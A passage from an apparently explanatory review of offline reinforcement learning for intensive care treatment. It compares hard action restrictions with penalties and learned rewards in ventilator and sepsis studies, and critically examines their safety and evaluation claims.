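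The reasoning is that doctors avoid dangerous combinations, so those combinations won't appear in the data. The restriction is hard, but the set of allowed actions, C(s), is the same for every patient. If doctors used a combination once, for a patient with an unusual lung condition, the policy may recommend it for anyone. Yousuf and colleagues recognize that unsafe actions in the records can remain available. They plan to work with clinicians to identify these actions and to add ventilation guidelines later.

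The shorter list also makes up for a weakness in how the team estimates Q-values. Many of the 1,870 combinations are rare, so the network gives each level of each setting its own value and adds the six values together:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a₁) + Q₂(s, a₂) + … + Q₆(s, a₆)

This lets the network learn about a PEEP level from every patient who received it, whatever their other settings were. But a sum can't represent harm that comes only from a combination. Suppose the network gives low tidal volume a value of 5 and normal volume a value of 4, and gives low oxygen a value of 3 and normal oxygen a value of 2. Low volume with low oxygen then has the highest total, 8, even if the two together would deprive the patient of oxygen. If no doctor ever used that pair, the restriction removes it from the policy's options.

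*The "respiratory envelope", an aviation-inspired framework for patient tailored mechanical ventilation* (2026) notes that lung-protective strategies typically use separate static variables. Separate limits can allow a harmful combination of settings even when each setting is within its own limit.

### Settings that are numbers

The control mode has two options, but the other five settings are continuous. A policy that works with levels recommends a range, which someone has to convert into a number. Yousuf and colleagues tested how much this conversion matters by using a separate network to measure how closely a policy's settings resemble those that doctors gave to similar patients. The scores are log-likelihoods, and higher scores mean a closer match.

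The reference policy scored −0.38. Sorting its settings into levels and then converting each level back to its most common value lowered the score to −36. Using the average value in each level instead lowered it to −619, and picking a random value lowered it to −2,453. These differences are huge, but some may not be clinically important. Doctors probably favor round numbers, so the network could assign 43.7% oxygen a very low likelihood even if it has almost the same effect as 45%.

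To avoid the conversion, the team adapted two offline algorithms to handle discrete choices and continuous settings together. *Implicit Q-learning* (IQL) does not estimate the value of actions outside the data. *EDAC* trains several networks and lowers an action's value when their estimates differ. Neither version uses the list of 1,870 combinations, so both rely on soft guidance within broad ranges. For example, the range for tidal volume is 3 to 12 mL/kg, and its upper limit is twice the usual protective target.

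| Policy | Estimated value | Closeness to the records |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | −8.83 | – |
| IQL, mixed settings | −6.90 | −0.38 |
| Conservative Q-learning, 1,870 combinations | −5.42 | −28.53 |
| EDAC, mixed settings | −3.02 | −38.13 |

Policies that differ more from the treatment in the records have higher estimated values. These estimates should be treated with caution because FQE is least reliable for actions that rarely appear in the records. Yousuf and colleagues think clinicians are most likely to accept the IQL policy, even though it has the lowest estimated value of the three learned policies.

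They also show why a comparison like DeepVent's can mislead. Across all patients, the tidal volumes their policies chose had a similar distribution to the clinicians'. But once they accounted for each patient's condition and other settings, the closeness score for tidal volume was −12 for IQL and −168 for EDAC. The EDAC policy chose common volumes for patients who would not normally receive them.

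The team's comparison of two rewards may explain why reward shaping failed in den Hengst and colleagues' study. The team's own reward combines safe ranges for measurements such as blood oxygen with ventilator-free days, which count days alive and off the ventilator. With this reward, the correlation between a patient's average Q-value and time in the safe ranges was 0.37. When the team replaced ventilator-free days with +100 for survival and −100 for death, the correlation was only 0.04, because the large final reward outweighed the small rewards for staying in the safe ranges. It is unknown whether the same thing happened in the guideline study, and a higher correlation doesn't mean that patients would do better.

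The conference version, *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL with Hybrid Actions* (2026), keeps the restricted action space and the six ventilator settings, whereas earlier studies covered two or three. The 2025 version announced a prospective study in German, Spanish and Polish hospitals.

### What does "safety-guaranteed" mean?

Yu and colleagues describe their ventilator method as "safety-guaranteed". It extends DeepVent's conservative Q-learning with a transformer, a type of neural network that can use a patient's recent history as well as their current state. The policy chooses among 13,440 combinations of five ventilator settings, and no rule excludes any of them.

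The safety feature is a penalty on the values of actions that doctors did not take. It becomes stronger when the model is uncertain:

penalty weight = α₀ × e^(βu)

Here u is the model's uncertainty, and α₀ and β are constants. If α₀ were 0.1 and β were 2, for example, the weight would be 0.1 when u is 0 and about 0.74 when u is 1. This is soft guidance because it makes the policy less likely to choose an unfamiliar setting for an unusual patient but doesn't rule that setting out.

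The uncertainty measure is also questionable. The network computes a number for each step in the patient's recent history, and u is the variance of those numbers. A patient whose condition changes quickly could have a high u even if the records contain many similar patients. Training could push u towards zero, because a smaller u reduces the penalty and no other part of the published training objective counteracts this.

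The study also tested its policies on 98 *digital twins*, simulated patients built from a model of the heart and lungs and calibrated with data from a hospital in Aachen. This is a better feature of the study because a simulator, unlike a set of records, can respond to settings that no doctor chose. The team checked whether each policy kept blood oxygen at 60 mmHg or more, carbon dioxide at 60 mmHg or less, and peak airway pressure at 35 cmH2O or less.

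| Policy | FQE score | Met all three targets |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 0.46 | 43.88% |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | 0.63 | 41.83% |
| DeepVent's method | 0.79 | 34.69% |
| Transformer method | 0.87 | 47.96% |

The "safety-guaranteed" policy missed at least one target more than half of the time. Its success rate corresponds to 47 of the 98 simulated patients, compared with 43 for the clinicians. Some failures may be unavoidable, since there may be no setting that produces good blood gases in very damaged lungs. But doctors directly control peak pressure in the type of ventilation studied, so a hard restriction could have excluded settings that exceed the pressure limit.

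The table also gives reason to doubt evaluations that use only FQE. DeepVent's method scored far above the clinicians in FQE but met the simulated targets less often, so a high FQE score did not ensure safe settings in the simulator. The two tests measure different things, since FQE estimates a reward that includes 90-day survival and the simulator measures gas exchange and pressure. Yu and colleagues still see the mismatch as a warning about relying on past records alone.

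### Who decides what is allowed?

| Study | What it restricts | Source of the limits | How the team tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| den Hengst and colleagues | Settings that break guideline rules | Clinical guidelines | FQE and reweighted patient records |
| Roggeveen and colleagues | Large changes, and when ventilation may stop | The research team | Off-policy evaluation with six reward weightings |
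| Yousuf and colleagues | Combinations absent from the records, in one version | Past practice | FQE and closeness to the records |
| Yu and colleagues | Nothing; unfamiliar actions get a penalty | Past practice | FQE and simulated patients |
| Kondrup and colleagues | Nothing; unfamiliar actions get a penalty | Past practice | FQE and the distribution of settings |

Only den Hengst and colleagues report results for the same kind of learner with and without a hard restriction. Their study is therefore the best evidence here on how much a restriction lowers performance, although it measures performance by estimated return. A simulator could provide a stronger test, which none of these studies ran. Researchers could run one policy on the same digital twins with and without a guideline filter, and count how often each version injures the lungs or leaves the patient short of oxygen.

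The source of the limits matters most when doctors' habits differ from the guidelines. Suppose a patient is receiving a tidal volume of 12 mL/kg. A restriction based on past practice permits this if doctors have used it before with the same values for the other settings, while a guideline rule with a maximum of 8 mL/kg forbids it. A one-step rule for tidal volume would allow the policy to continue at 12 because it limits only the size of the next change.

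Combining the one-step and guideline rules could leave C(s) empty, as with the vasopressor rules. If tidal volume has levels of 6, 8, 10 and 12 mL/kg, the one-step rule allows this patient 10 or 12, while the guideline rule allows 6 or 8.

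## Can an unsafe action be discouraged instead of forbidden?

The patient on 12 mL/kg has no allowed setting because both rules are hard constraints. If the team turned the rules into penalties, every setting would stay available, and the policy could choose the one that broke the rules least. But the policy could also break a rule when another setting broke none, if the estimated reward was large enough to outweigh the penalty.

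### How large does a penalty have to be?

In state s1 of the invented two-step example, the forbidden action X gives a reward of 10 and the allowed action Y gives 2. Starting with B instead of A avoids s1 and gives a reward of 5. Suppose the team leaves X available but subtracts a penalty λ from its reward.

| Penalty λ | Value of X | Policy starting in s0 | Patient who reaches s1 another way |
|---|---|---|---|
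| Below 5 | Above 5 | A, then X | X |
| Between 5 and 8 | Between 2 and 5 | B | X |
| Above 8 | Below 2 | B | Y |

With a penalty of 6, X is worth 4. For patients who start in s0, the policy takes the route through B and never uses X, so a test on those patients would find no violations. But a patient who arrives in s1 another way, such as by transfer from another hospital, still gets X, because 4 is more than 2. Only a penalty above 8 prevents this.

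In general, the penalty has to exceed the gap between the forbidden action and the best allowed one, in every state that a patient might reach:

λ > Q(s, X) − max Q(s, a), over a in C(s)

The Q-values here exclude the penalty. The gap differs between patients, and it changes whenever the team changes another part of the reward. Estimation error can also widen the gap, as it may have for the bypass patient. If a few lucky outcomes made X look worth 15, the two thresholds would rise from 5 and 8 to 10 and 13.

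One way to choose λ is to make the penalty so high that even the least rewarding safe course beats the most rewarding unsafe one, as *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) does. With the AI Clinician's reward of +100 for survival and −100 for death, no two true values can differ by more than 200, so an immediate penalty above 200 would always be enough. A neural network can still produce estimates outside the possible range, as the standard ventilator policy in Kondrup and colleagues' study did.

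Some teams penalize the harm instead of the action that leads to it. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that a large enough finite penalty on failure makes the best policy avoid failure wherever possible, provided that failure happens within a fixed time once it is unavoidable. Any larger penalty also works in theory, but a very large one can cause numerical problems. Teams often can't calculate the smallest sufficient penalty, because it depends on how the system behaves. It also depends on the delay between the decision and the penalty. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, a penalty that arrives 20 steps after the decision counts for only 12% of its size, but if γ is 0.99, it counts for 82%.

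A penalty for harm can backfire if the reward also penalizes time. *ROSARL* (2023) gives a small example in which a learner with too small a penalty for the unsafe state learns to enter it, because this ends the deductions for continuing. A clinical reward could have the same flaw. If it deducted 1 point for every four-hour step and 10 points for death, and gave nothing for survival, an immediate death would score −10 and a recovery over 20 steps would score −20.

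Penalties are also a poor way to make a policy use a risky treatment occasionally. In an example by Massiani and colleagues, the best policy within a set risk limit takes the risky action 10% of the time. The learned policy always takes it if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. With a penalty of exactly 10, every frequency from 0 to 100% scores the same, so the penalty doesn't steer the algorithm toward 10%.

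Penalties are also harder to apply in offline learning, because the algorithm receives one only at recorded steps where a clinician took the forbidden action. If no clinician ever gave a certain dose to a certain kind of patient, no record carries the penalty, and a neural network must extrapolate the dose's value. The team can avoid this by subtracting λ directly from the Q-value of every forbidden action when the policy chooses an action.

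### Penalizing four hazards in the AI Clinician

The original AI Clinician was rewarded for patient survival and had no rules against dangerous doses. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) set out to add such rules in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. They used expert opinion and published research to define four hazards, two of undertreatment and two of overtreatment, then counted how often clinicians had made each hazardous choice in 984,269 recorded decisions from MIMIC-III.

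In the table, blood pressure is mean arterial pressure in mmHg. Central venous pressure, measured in a large vein near the heart, is a rough sign of how much fluid is in the circulation.

| Hazard | Patients at risk | Decisions | Clinicians chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: no vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | Blood pressure below 55 | 29,089 | 54% |
| B: the highest vasopressor dose, over 0.65 | Blood pressure above 95 | 118,869 | 2.5% |
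| C: no fluid | Blood pressure 55 or less, central venous pressure 5 or less | 661 | 54% |
| D: the highest fluid dose, over 240 mL an hour | Blood pressure 75 or more, over 10 litres of accumulated fluid, central venous pressure 15 or more | 9,409 | 37% |

The original AI Clinician chose hazards A, B and D less often than the clinicians did. For C, the difference was not statistically significant. Because doctors have no agreed cut-off for low or high blood pressure, the team repeated the comparison with a range of thresholds.

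The clinicians' figures are not a simple count of mistakes. Hazard A was more common in patients with less organ failure and lower lactate, so doctors may have accepted low blood pressure in people who were otherwise fairly well. The team tried to exclude patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment, but thinks some remained.

The researchers then retrained the model, subtracting 30 points from the reward wherever a clinician's recorded decision met one of the four definitions. They found the size of this penalty by trial and error.

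| Policy | Hazardous choices | Share of all decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 21,489 | 2.2% |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 | 2.0% |
| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 | 1.9% |

Festor and colleagues emphasize that the retrained model made 12% fewer hazardous choices than the clinicians, but the original model already made about 7% fewer. The penalty removed 1,150 of the original model's 20,079 hazardous choices, or just under 6%. These counts come from the training data, so they don't show how the penalty would work on new patients.

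A mask based on the same four definitions would have removed all 18,929 unsafe actions that remained and still left every patient with at least one allowed action. Hazards A and C apply only when blood pressure is low, and even together they permit a moderate dose of fluid. Hazards B and D apply only when blood pressure is normal or high, and they exclude only the highest doses.

The AI Clinician's patient clusters may explain why the penalty had so little effect. If the retrained model also made one recommendation per cluster, patients with blood pressures of 52 and 58 could get the same recommendation, although only the first meets the definition of hazard A. If 10% of the recorded uses of an action in a cluster were hazardous, the average penalty for that action would be 3 points instead of 30. A mask can check each patient's own blood pressure before the policy makes a recommendation.

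The paper describes its safety constraints as "intended to limit the action space", but its method changed the reward and left all the actions available. *Rewards and reprimands* (2022), a University of York blog post by Festor and Komorowski, has the same mismatch. It identifies the lack of hard-coded rules as a hazard and discusses limiting the action space, but then describes adding penalties. A hospital that took "limiting the action space" literally would wrongly expect the model to be unable to choose unsafe actions.

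Off-policy evaluation gave the retrained policy a median value of 90, compared with 99.5 for the original policy and 0 for the clinicians. Festor and colleagues conclude that the penalties made the policy safer without a substantial loss of performance, but these numbers support that only weakly. If the rewards were still +100 for survival and −100 for death, a value of 99.5 would mean that almost every patient with sepsis survived, and a value of 0 would mean that only about half of the clinicians' patients did. The 2018 paper, by contrast, gave the clinicians a value of 56.9.

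The fall from 99.5 to 90 is also hard to interpret because the two scores use different rewards. Festor and colleagues point out that the new reward deducts points for hazardous choices, so a policy's score could fall even if survival stayed the same. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) calls direct comparisons between policies trained on different rewards "ill-posed" for this reason. Scoring both policies on survival alone would avoid the problem.

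A penalty can also make a policy look better than it is. In Rhee's stroke study, penalizing early deterioration raised the learned policy's estimated advantage from 0.0069 to 0.0101, but most of that advantage disappeared after adjusting for severity.

### Following clinicians for milder cases

Another form of soft guidance changes the value estimates instead of the reward. Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A value-based deep reinforcement learning model with human expertise in optimal treatment*, used it in a sepsis algorithm called WD3QNE. It depends on the SOFA score, which rates organ failure from 0 to 24, with higher scores for sicker patients. When a patient's score is below 5, the learning target uses the clinician's recorded next action instead of the action with the highest estimated value:

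target = r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the clinician took in s′

For sicker patients, the target is a weighted average of two estimates of the best next value, one that tends to be too high and one that tends to be too low. Wu and colleagues limited the clinicians' role to milder cases because earlier research had found that patients with mild sepsis survived more often where a learned policy agreed more closely with the clinicians. The research found no such pattern in patients with severe sepsis.

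In the two-step example, this target gives A a value of 2, the same as a mask would, if the clinicians always chose Y in s1. If some of them chose X, its reward of 10 still raises the value of A. The policy can also still choose X in s1. The method adds information about the clinicians' habits in mild cases, but not a judgement about which doses are unacceptable.

| Policy | Estimated return | Estimated survival |
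|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 14.11 | 83.26% |
| Learned policy without the clinician step | 23.08 | 97.49% |
| Learned policy with the clinician step | 23.63 | 97.81% |

The clinician step added 0.32 percentage points, or five or six patients in a test set of about 1,700. The policy had almost all of its estimated advantage over clinicians without this step. The step reduced vasopressor doses compared with an unguided network, but the policy still gave more than the clinicians did.

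The survival figures are hard to believe. They imply that the policy would cut mortality from 16.7% to 2.2%, preventing about seven of every eight deaths, by changing only fluids and vasopressors. In the sepsis model that Gross analysed, no policy could achieve more than 87.5% survival.

Wu and colleagues inferred each policy's survival rate from its return, which they estimated with a doubly robust method. They grouped recorded patients by the return expected from the clinicians' own decisions and calculated the share who survived in each group. So a policy with a return of 23.63 received the survival rate of the patients in the matching group. But patients with a high expected return may have survived because they were less ill to begin with, and giving sicker patients the policy's doses wouldn't make them resemble that group.

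The conversion from return to survival rate also depends on which measurements the model uses, because Wu and colleagues used a different curve for each set of measurements. One network with 45 measurements had an estimated return of 20.37 and an estimated survival rate of 88.29%. Another, with 37 measurements, had a slightly lower estimated return of 20.20 but a higher estimated survival rate of 93.59%.

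When the evaluation was repeated on 1,500 patients from another database, estimated survival was 95.83% with the clinician step and 94.62% without it. This is some evidence that the step helps with different patients. But the second evaluation also converted returns into survival, so it doesn't test whether that conversion is right.

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, showed how much results like these can depend on the evaluation method. They compared ten sepsis policies using nine measures, three rewards and 13 groups of patients, in 17,550 evaluations. The algorithms' performance varied greatly with the measure and the reward, and a policy that picked treatments at random sometimes beat the learned ones.

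### Rules that add to an action's score

In *Delphi*, Tao, Qin and colleagues (2026) put explicit rules into a sepsis policy but weighed them against the learned values. Each rule in their system, also called Delphi, has the form "if this condition, then this treatment". The team translated some rules from clinical guidelines that physicians supplied. It extracted others from a neural network it had already trained on the records, keeping patterns that occurred often enough and measurements that strongly affected the network's Q-values.

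Rules extracted from the network are not clinical knowledge in the same sense as the guidelines. If the network overestimates the benefit of vasopressors because a few patients who received them happened to do well, a rule extracted from it can contain the same error and still look like medical advice.

Each rule produces a score for the treatment it recommends. One example recommends a medium vasopressor dose if blood pressure is low and lactate is high. For a patient with a blood pressure of 55 mmHg and lactate of 3.8 mmol/L, Delphi rates how well each condition fits, on a scale from 0 to 1. It multiplies these ratings by a learned weight for the rule:

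0.9 (low blood pressure) × 0.7 (high lactate) × 0.8 (weight of the rule) = 0.504

The paper rounds the first two numbers up, and the unrounded ones give about 0.46. Delphi then combines the rule scores with the network's Q-values to choose a treatment, so a strong enough Q-value can outweigh a guideline. Training can also weaken a guideline rule, because its weight can fall as low as 0. The rules are soft guidance, although Tao and colleagues call them "guardrails".

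To find out what the rules contributed, the team removed them and tested the system again:

| Measure | Without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted importance sampling (WIS) | 0.907 | 1.470 |
| WIS with capped weights | 0.857 | 1.280 |
| WIS averaged over 100 resamples | 0.798 | 0.782 |
| WIS with both changes | 0.622 | 0.715 |
| Doubly robust estimate | 0.710 | 1.290 |
| Error in matching clinicians' fluid doses (lower is better) | 0.883 | 0.786 |
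| Error in matching clinicians' vasopressor doses (lower is better) | 0.403 | 0.207 |
| Agreement with clinicians, by patient | 0.5500 | 0.5497 |
| Agreement with clinicians, by time step | 0.400 | 0.560 |

Seven of the nine measures were better with the rules. Agreement by patient hardly changed, and WIS was slightly worse when averaged over random resamples of the patients, even though the rules had a large advantage in ordinary WIS. Resampling cut the full system's estimate by almost half, from 1.470 to 0.782, which suggests that the ordinary estimate depends heavily on a few patients.

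These measures estimate reward or similarity to clinicians, not the number of dangerous recommendations, so the comparison can't establish Tao and colleagues' claim that the rules ensure clinical safety. A count of dangerous recommendations, like the one for the AI Clinician, would have tested that claim directly.

Eight intensive care physicians also rated treatment decisions for 50 real patients, without being told whether a decision came from Delphi or from the patient's doctors. They were willing to adopt 83.75% of Delphi's decisions and 78% of the doctors'. On a seven-point scale, Delphi's decisions averaged 5.01 for safety and 5.20 for trust, compared with 4.54 and 4.78 for the doctors' decisions.

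Delphi's recommendations came with explanations written by a language model, so it is hard to attribute these ratings to the rules. A clear explanation can make a treatment seem safer and more trustworthy even if it is no better. It could also show the physicians which decisions came from a computer. The physicians spent 12.1 seconds on each of Delphi's suggestions and 4.2 seconds on each of the doctors' decisions. Tao and colleagues see this as a sign of deeper reflection, but Delphi's suggestions may have had more text to read.

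In another comparison, physicians rated Delphi's safety at 4.0 and that of a basic reinforcement learning policy at 3.8, but again only Delphi gave explanations. A better test would show physicians Delphi's recommendations made with and without its rules, with the same kind of explanation for both. The most common reasons physicians gave for rejecting Delphi's advice were that it left out key factors (30%) and that the treatment seemed too simple (25%).

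Festor and colleagues put four clinician-defined hazards into a sepsis policy's reward in 2022, and den Hengst and colleagues used guideline rules to filter ventilator settings in 2024. Tao and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, no earlier work had used "such a rule-based RL framework for clinical treatment tasks". The two earlier studies contradict this claim if it is read broadly, but Delphi's combination of trainable rule weights, network-derived rules and learned Q-values may still be new.

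### When soft guidance is the better choice

A penalty suits a harm that increases gradually, such as the harm from a sudden change in vasopressor dose, because the penalty can rise steadily with the size of the change. A mask with a limit of 0.75 forbids a change of 0.76 but treats one of 0.74 as harmless, even though the danger to the patient doesn't jump at 0.75.

Soft guidance also suits a treatment that doctors want to use sparingly but can't do without. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) rewards a reduction in organ failure and deducts points for vasopressor use. The danger is setting the deduction too high. The study's organ-failure score already uses the vasopressor dose to measure circulatory failure, so the reward penalizes each dose twice. Fang and colleagues' hand-designed costs produced a policy that never recommended a vasopressor.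 The 2026 study includes a useful check for this problem, which measures whether the policy increases treatment appropriately when a patient gets worse.

Penalties can also settle a conflict between rules. For the patient on a tidal volume of 12 mL/kg, suppose the policy loses 1 point for every mL/kg above the guideline maximum of 8, and 3 points for every level it moves beyond the first.

| New tidal volume | Guideline penalty | Penalty for moving too fast | Total |
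|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 10 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 8 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

If the settings are otherwise equally good, the policy chooses 10 now and 8 at the next step. If the penalty for moving too fast were only 1 point per level, the policy would instead go straight to 8, so clinicians need to decide which violation is worse.

Exceptions to a hard rule are a weak argument for replacing it with a penalty. Festor and colleagues mention patients with bleeding around the brain and narrowed blood vessels, whose doctors may deliberately keep their blood pressure high. A hard rule against hazard B would block that treatment. A penalty helps only if the state records the diagnosis, because otherwise the policy can't distinguish these patients from others with high blood pressure. But if the state records it, the team can write the exception into the hard rule instead.

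A team can also combine the two methods by forbidding choices that clinicians would always refuse and penalizing those that are merely undesirable. For vasopressors, it could forbid dose changes above 0.75 and penalize smaller ones by an amount that grows with their size. The penalty would discourage the jump from 0.04 to 0.786, which the hard limit allows.

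## How does this differ from learning a reward from human feedback?

A penalty is a number, and clinicians may have no good way to choose it. Festor and colleagues settled on 30 points by trial and error. Clinicians can more easily say which of two treatments they would prefer for a patient. *Preference-based reinforcement learning* turns many such choices into a reward. Developers use a version of it, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, to train chatbots. Like a penalty, a learned reward makes some actions more attractive than others but doesn't remove any.

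### From comparisons to a policy

*Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control* (2025) traces learning a reward from human feedback to Christiano and colleagues (2017). People first compare pairs of items. Each item can be a single recommendation or a *trajectory*, the sequence of one patient's states and treatments. In the version in *PrefMoE* (2026), the rater picks one of two trajectory segments or calls a tie.

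The team then fits a *reward model*, a function that scores each item. It assumes that the bigger the difference between two scores, the more consistently people choose the item with the higher one:

P(i preferred to j) = σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

This is the Bradley–Terry model. For a trajectory, r_i is the sum of the rewards at each step. Training looks for scores that make the raters' actual choices probable, by minimizing

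loss = −[ y log P + (1 − y) log(1 − P) ]

where y is 1 if the rater chose i, 0 if the rater chose j, and 0.5 for a tie. If the scores are 2 and 1, for example, the model expects people to choose the first item 73% of the time. The loss is 0.31 if the rater did so and 1.31 if not, so a surprising choice changes the scores more.

Finally, an algorithm trains a policy to maximize the learned reward, just as it would with a hand-written one.

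The model's predicted probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same probabilities as 2 and 1, so a high score doesn't mean that a treatment is good. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore calls a reward model a proxy, and recommends judging it by how well it predicts new comparisons and by the behavior it produces. If both doses in a comparison are dangerous, the model learns only which one is less bad.

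### What is a 95% preference worth?

Suppose clinicians compare treatments X and Y for the same kind of patient, and 95% choose Y. Setting σ(r_Y − r_X) to 0.95 gives a reward gap of ln(0.95 / 0.05) = ln 19 ≈ 2.9.

| Share who choose Y | Reward gap |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 75% | 1.1 |
| 95% | 2.9 |
| 99% | 4.6 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 |
| 100% | Infinite |

Other parts of the reward can outweigh a gap of 2.9. Suppose the team adds a reward for survival, and a few lucky outcomes make X look 4 points better on it. X then scores about 1.1 points higher than Y overall, although 19 out of 20 clinicians would choose Y. Prohibiting X corresponds to an infinite gap, which no other part of the reward can outweigh.

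In practice, even unanimous comparisons produce only a finite gap between scores. The loss keeps falling as the gap grows, but training eventually stops, and many teams also penalize large scores. Adding thousands of comparisons in which a forbidden dose always loses would therefore give the dose a low score but not rule it out.

The gap also measures how much clinicians agree on which action is better, not how much more harmful the other action is. Every clinician might prefer a tidal volume of 6 mL/kg to either 7 or 15. Both preferences would be unanimous, so the comparisons wouldn't show that 15 is far more dangerous than 7.

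### Inferring a reward from recorded decisions

*Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward that would explain clinicians' recorded decisions, assuming that those decisions were close to the best available. Clinicians don't have to compare anything. This goes further than imitating their decisions, because a policy trained on the reward can choose different actions to reach the same goal.

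In *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019) applied inverse reinforcement learning to taking patients off a ventilator. They used 707 MIMIC-III admissions in which patients received the sedative propofol, 566 for training and 141 for testing. They excluded patients who spent less than 24 hours on a ventilator or had no successful discharge. Every ten minutes, the policy chose whether the patient should be on the ventilator and which of four propofol levels to give.

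The team wrote the terms of the reward with guidance from clinicians at a Pennsylvania hospital, and inferred only the seven weights. The terms covered:

- vital signs within a normal range
- sharp changes in vital signs
- coming off the ventilator
- staying off it
- being off it with unsuitable oxygen readings or settings
- staying on it
- going back on it

For each candidate set of weights, the algorithm calculated the best possible Q-values. It assumed that clinicians chose action a with a probability proportional to

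e^(αQ*(s, a))

where α controls how reliably they pick the best action. With only two actions, this is the Bradley–Terry formula with αQ* as the score. Each recorded decision therefore works like a comparison that the chosen treatment won. The algorithm searched for weights that made the recorded decisions likely, then tested the resulting policy against doctors' decisions for new patients.

| Reward weights | Both decisions matched | Ventilator matched | Sedative matched |
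|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred from the records | 53.9% | 99.7% | 54.2% |
| All equal | 53.5% | 99.6% | 53.9% |
| Three random sets | 14.1–23.5% | 34.9–45.7% | 39.1–54.1% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that doctors care most about stable vital signs and time on the ventilator, because the reward terms for these received weights of 0.26 and 0.28, about twice the 0.14 that each term would have if all were weighted equally. But equal weights matched the doctors' decisions almost as well, so the records are weak evidence for either set of priorities.

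The weights are also hard to interpret. Going back on the ventilator received a weight of only 0.02, although the study treats it as an adverse event. Because this happens much less often than a vital-sign reading, comparing their weights doesn't show which matters more to doctors. The study also describes the largest weight as a penalty for each extra hour on the ventilator, but its printed formula adds that weight to the reward.

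The 99.7% match on ventilator decisions is not very impressive, because a policy that always continued the current treatment would also match nearly every time. Someone who spends 24 hours on a ventilator has 144 ten-minute steps and probably only a few changes. For sedation, the policy based on the inferred reward matched only 44.5% of decisions for the patients whose care had gone best, those who needed intubation once and passed their breathing trials, compared with 63.4% for patients who needed intubation more than once.

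*Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* (Yu and Huang, 2023) later applied the same idea to sepsis. It took some reward terms from the criteria for diagnosing sepsis, such as organ-failure scores, blood pressure and lactate. It added blood oxygen and clotting time, which a separate model had linked to mortality, and inferred the weights from the records. Clinical knowledge can therefore determine what a reward measures even when nobody knows how much each measurement should count.

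Missing information can distort this kind of inference. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which doctors always choose correctly, using treatment A for low blood pressure and B for high blood pressure, but the records omit blood pressure. If 25% of patients have low blood pressure, the algorithm infers that B is better and that doctors choose wrongly a quarter of the time.

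They tested how far missing information could explain treatment decisions for low blood pressure in MIMIC-IV. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning matched 63% of the decisions when it had all the recorded measurements, and 55% when it had only the time. Adding adjustments to the reward for each patient's stay raised both to about 90%, and the adjustments were less than half as large with all the measurements as with only the time.

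This is consistent with doctors using information missing from the records, but doesn't prove that they did. Each stay could have up to 120 adjustments of its own, so a closer match was almost inevitable. Differences between doctors' habits could also make the adjustments necessary. Benac and colleagues also assume that the doctors were nearly optimal.

### Learning preferences from discharge summaries

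Comparing patients' outcomes avoids assuming that every recorded decision was good. For septic shock, *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) pairs every trajectory that went well with every one that went badly, then fits a Bradley–Terry reward that scores the successful trajectory in each pair higher. Clinicians don't compare the trajectories. With 100 patients in each group, this gives 10,000 pairs but information from only 200 patients. The patients who did badly may also have been sicker from the start.

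*Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* gets closer to clinicians' judgements by using what they wrote. A language model scored each intensive care stay in MIMIC-IV from 1 to 5, based on its discharge summary. Patients who died got 1 or 2, and survivors got 3 to 5 depending on how well they recovered. The final data covered 25,370 stays.

The model also gave each summary a relevance rating from 0 to 1, based on how much information it contained about sepsis treatment. The team weighted each pair of stays by the difference in their scores times both relevance ratings. For example, if one stay scored 5 and the other scored 1, with relevance ratings of 0.9 and 0.8, the pair's weight would be 4 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 2.88. If the second stay had scored 4, the weight would be 0.72. The loss also requires a bigger reward gap when the scores are further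 apart, which adds some of the information about severity that a simple preference lacks.

Three clinicians scored 150 of the summaries. The language model agreed with them (weighted kappa of 0.910, where 1 is perfect agreement) almost as well as they agreed with one another (0.917). This supports the model's scoring of the summaries, but the clinicians were judging completed stays and did not say which dose they would have given.

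The learned reward tracked recovery better than a reward based only on survival. Its correlation with days free of organ support was 0.48, against 0.38 for the survival-based reward, but its correlation with mortality was slightly weaker (−0.57 against −0.64). When the team shuffled the scores between patients and retrained the reward, the correlations almost disappeared.

The team then trained a policy on this reward and measured how far each patient's treatment differed from its recommendations. A one-standard-deviation increase in this difference was associated with 0.84 fewer days free of organ support in the first week, a stronger association than for policies trained on other rewards. The same pattern appeared, more weakly, in 4,404 patients from Amsterdam.

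Severity of illness could explain part of this pattern. The policy favored little treatment for milder cases and moderate treatment for severe ones. Patients who deteriorated and needed high doses would therefore have received treatment furthest from its recommendations, and would also have recovered more slowly. The analysis adjusted for how ill patients were at the start, but not for what happened later. A policy that chose treatments at random showed no consistent association with outcomes, but a policy that always recommended minimal treatment would be a better comparison.

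The team also changed the reward's meaning when they prepared it for training. To keep the numbers stable, they used the tanh function to limit each step's reward to between −1 and 1. This preserves the ranking of individual steps but can change the ranking of whole trajectories. Suppose one stay has step rewards of 3 and 0, and another has 1.4 and 1.4. The first has the higher total, 3 against 2.8. After applying tanh, the totals are about 1.0 and 1.8, so the second now ranks higher. The limit also means that the most harmful dose can score at most 2 points below the best one at the step when the patient receives it. If the estimated later results are better, they could make up that difference.

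### Writing a reward with medR

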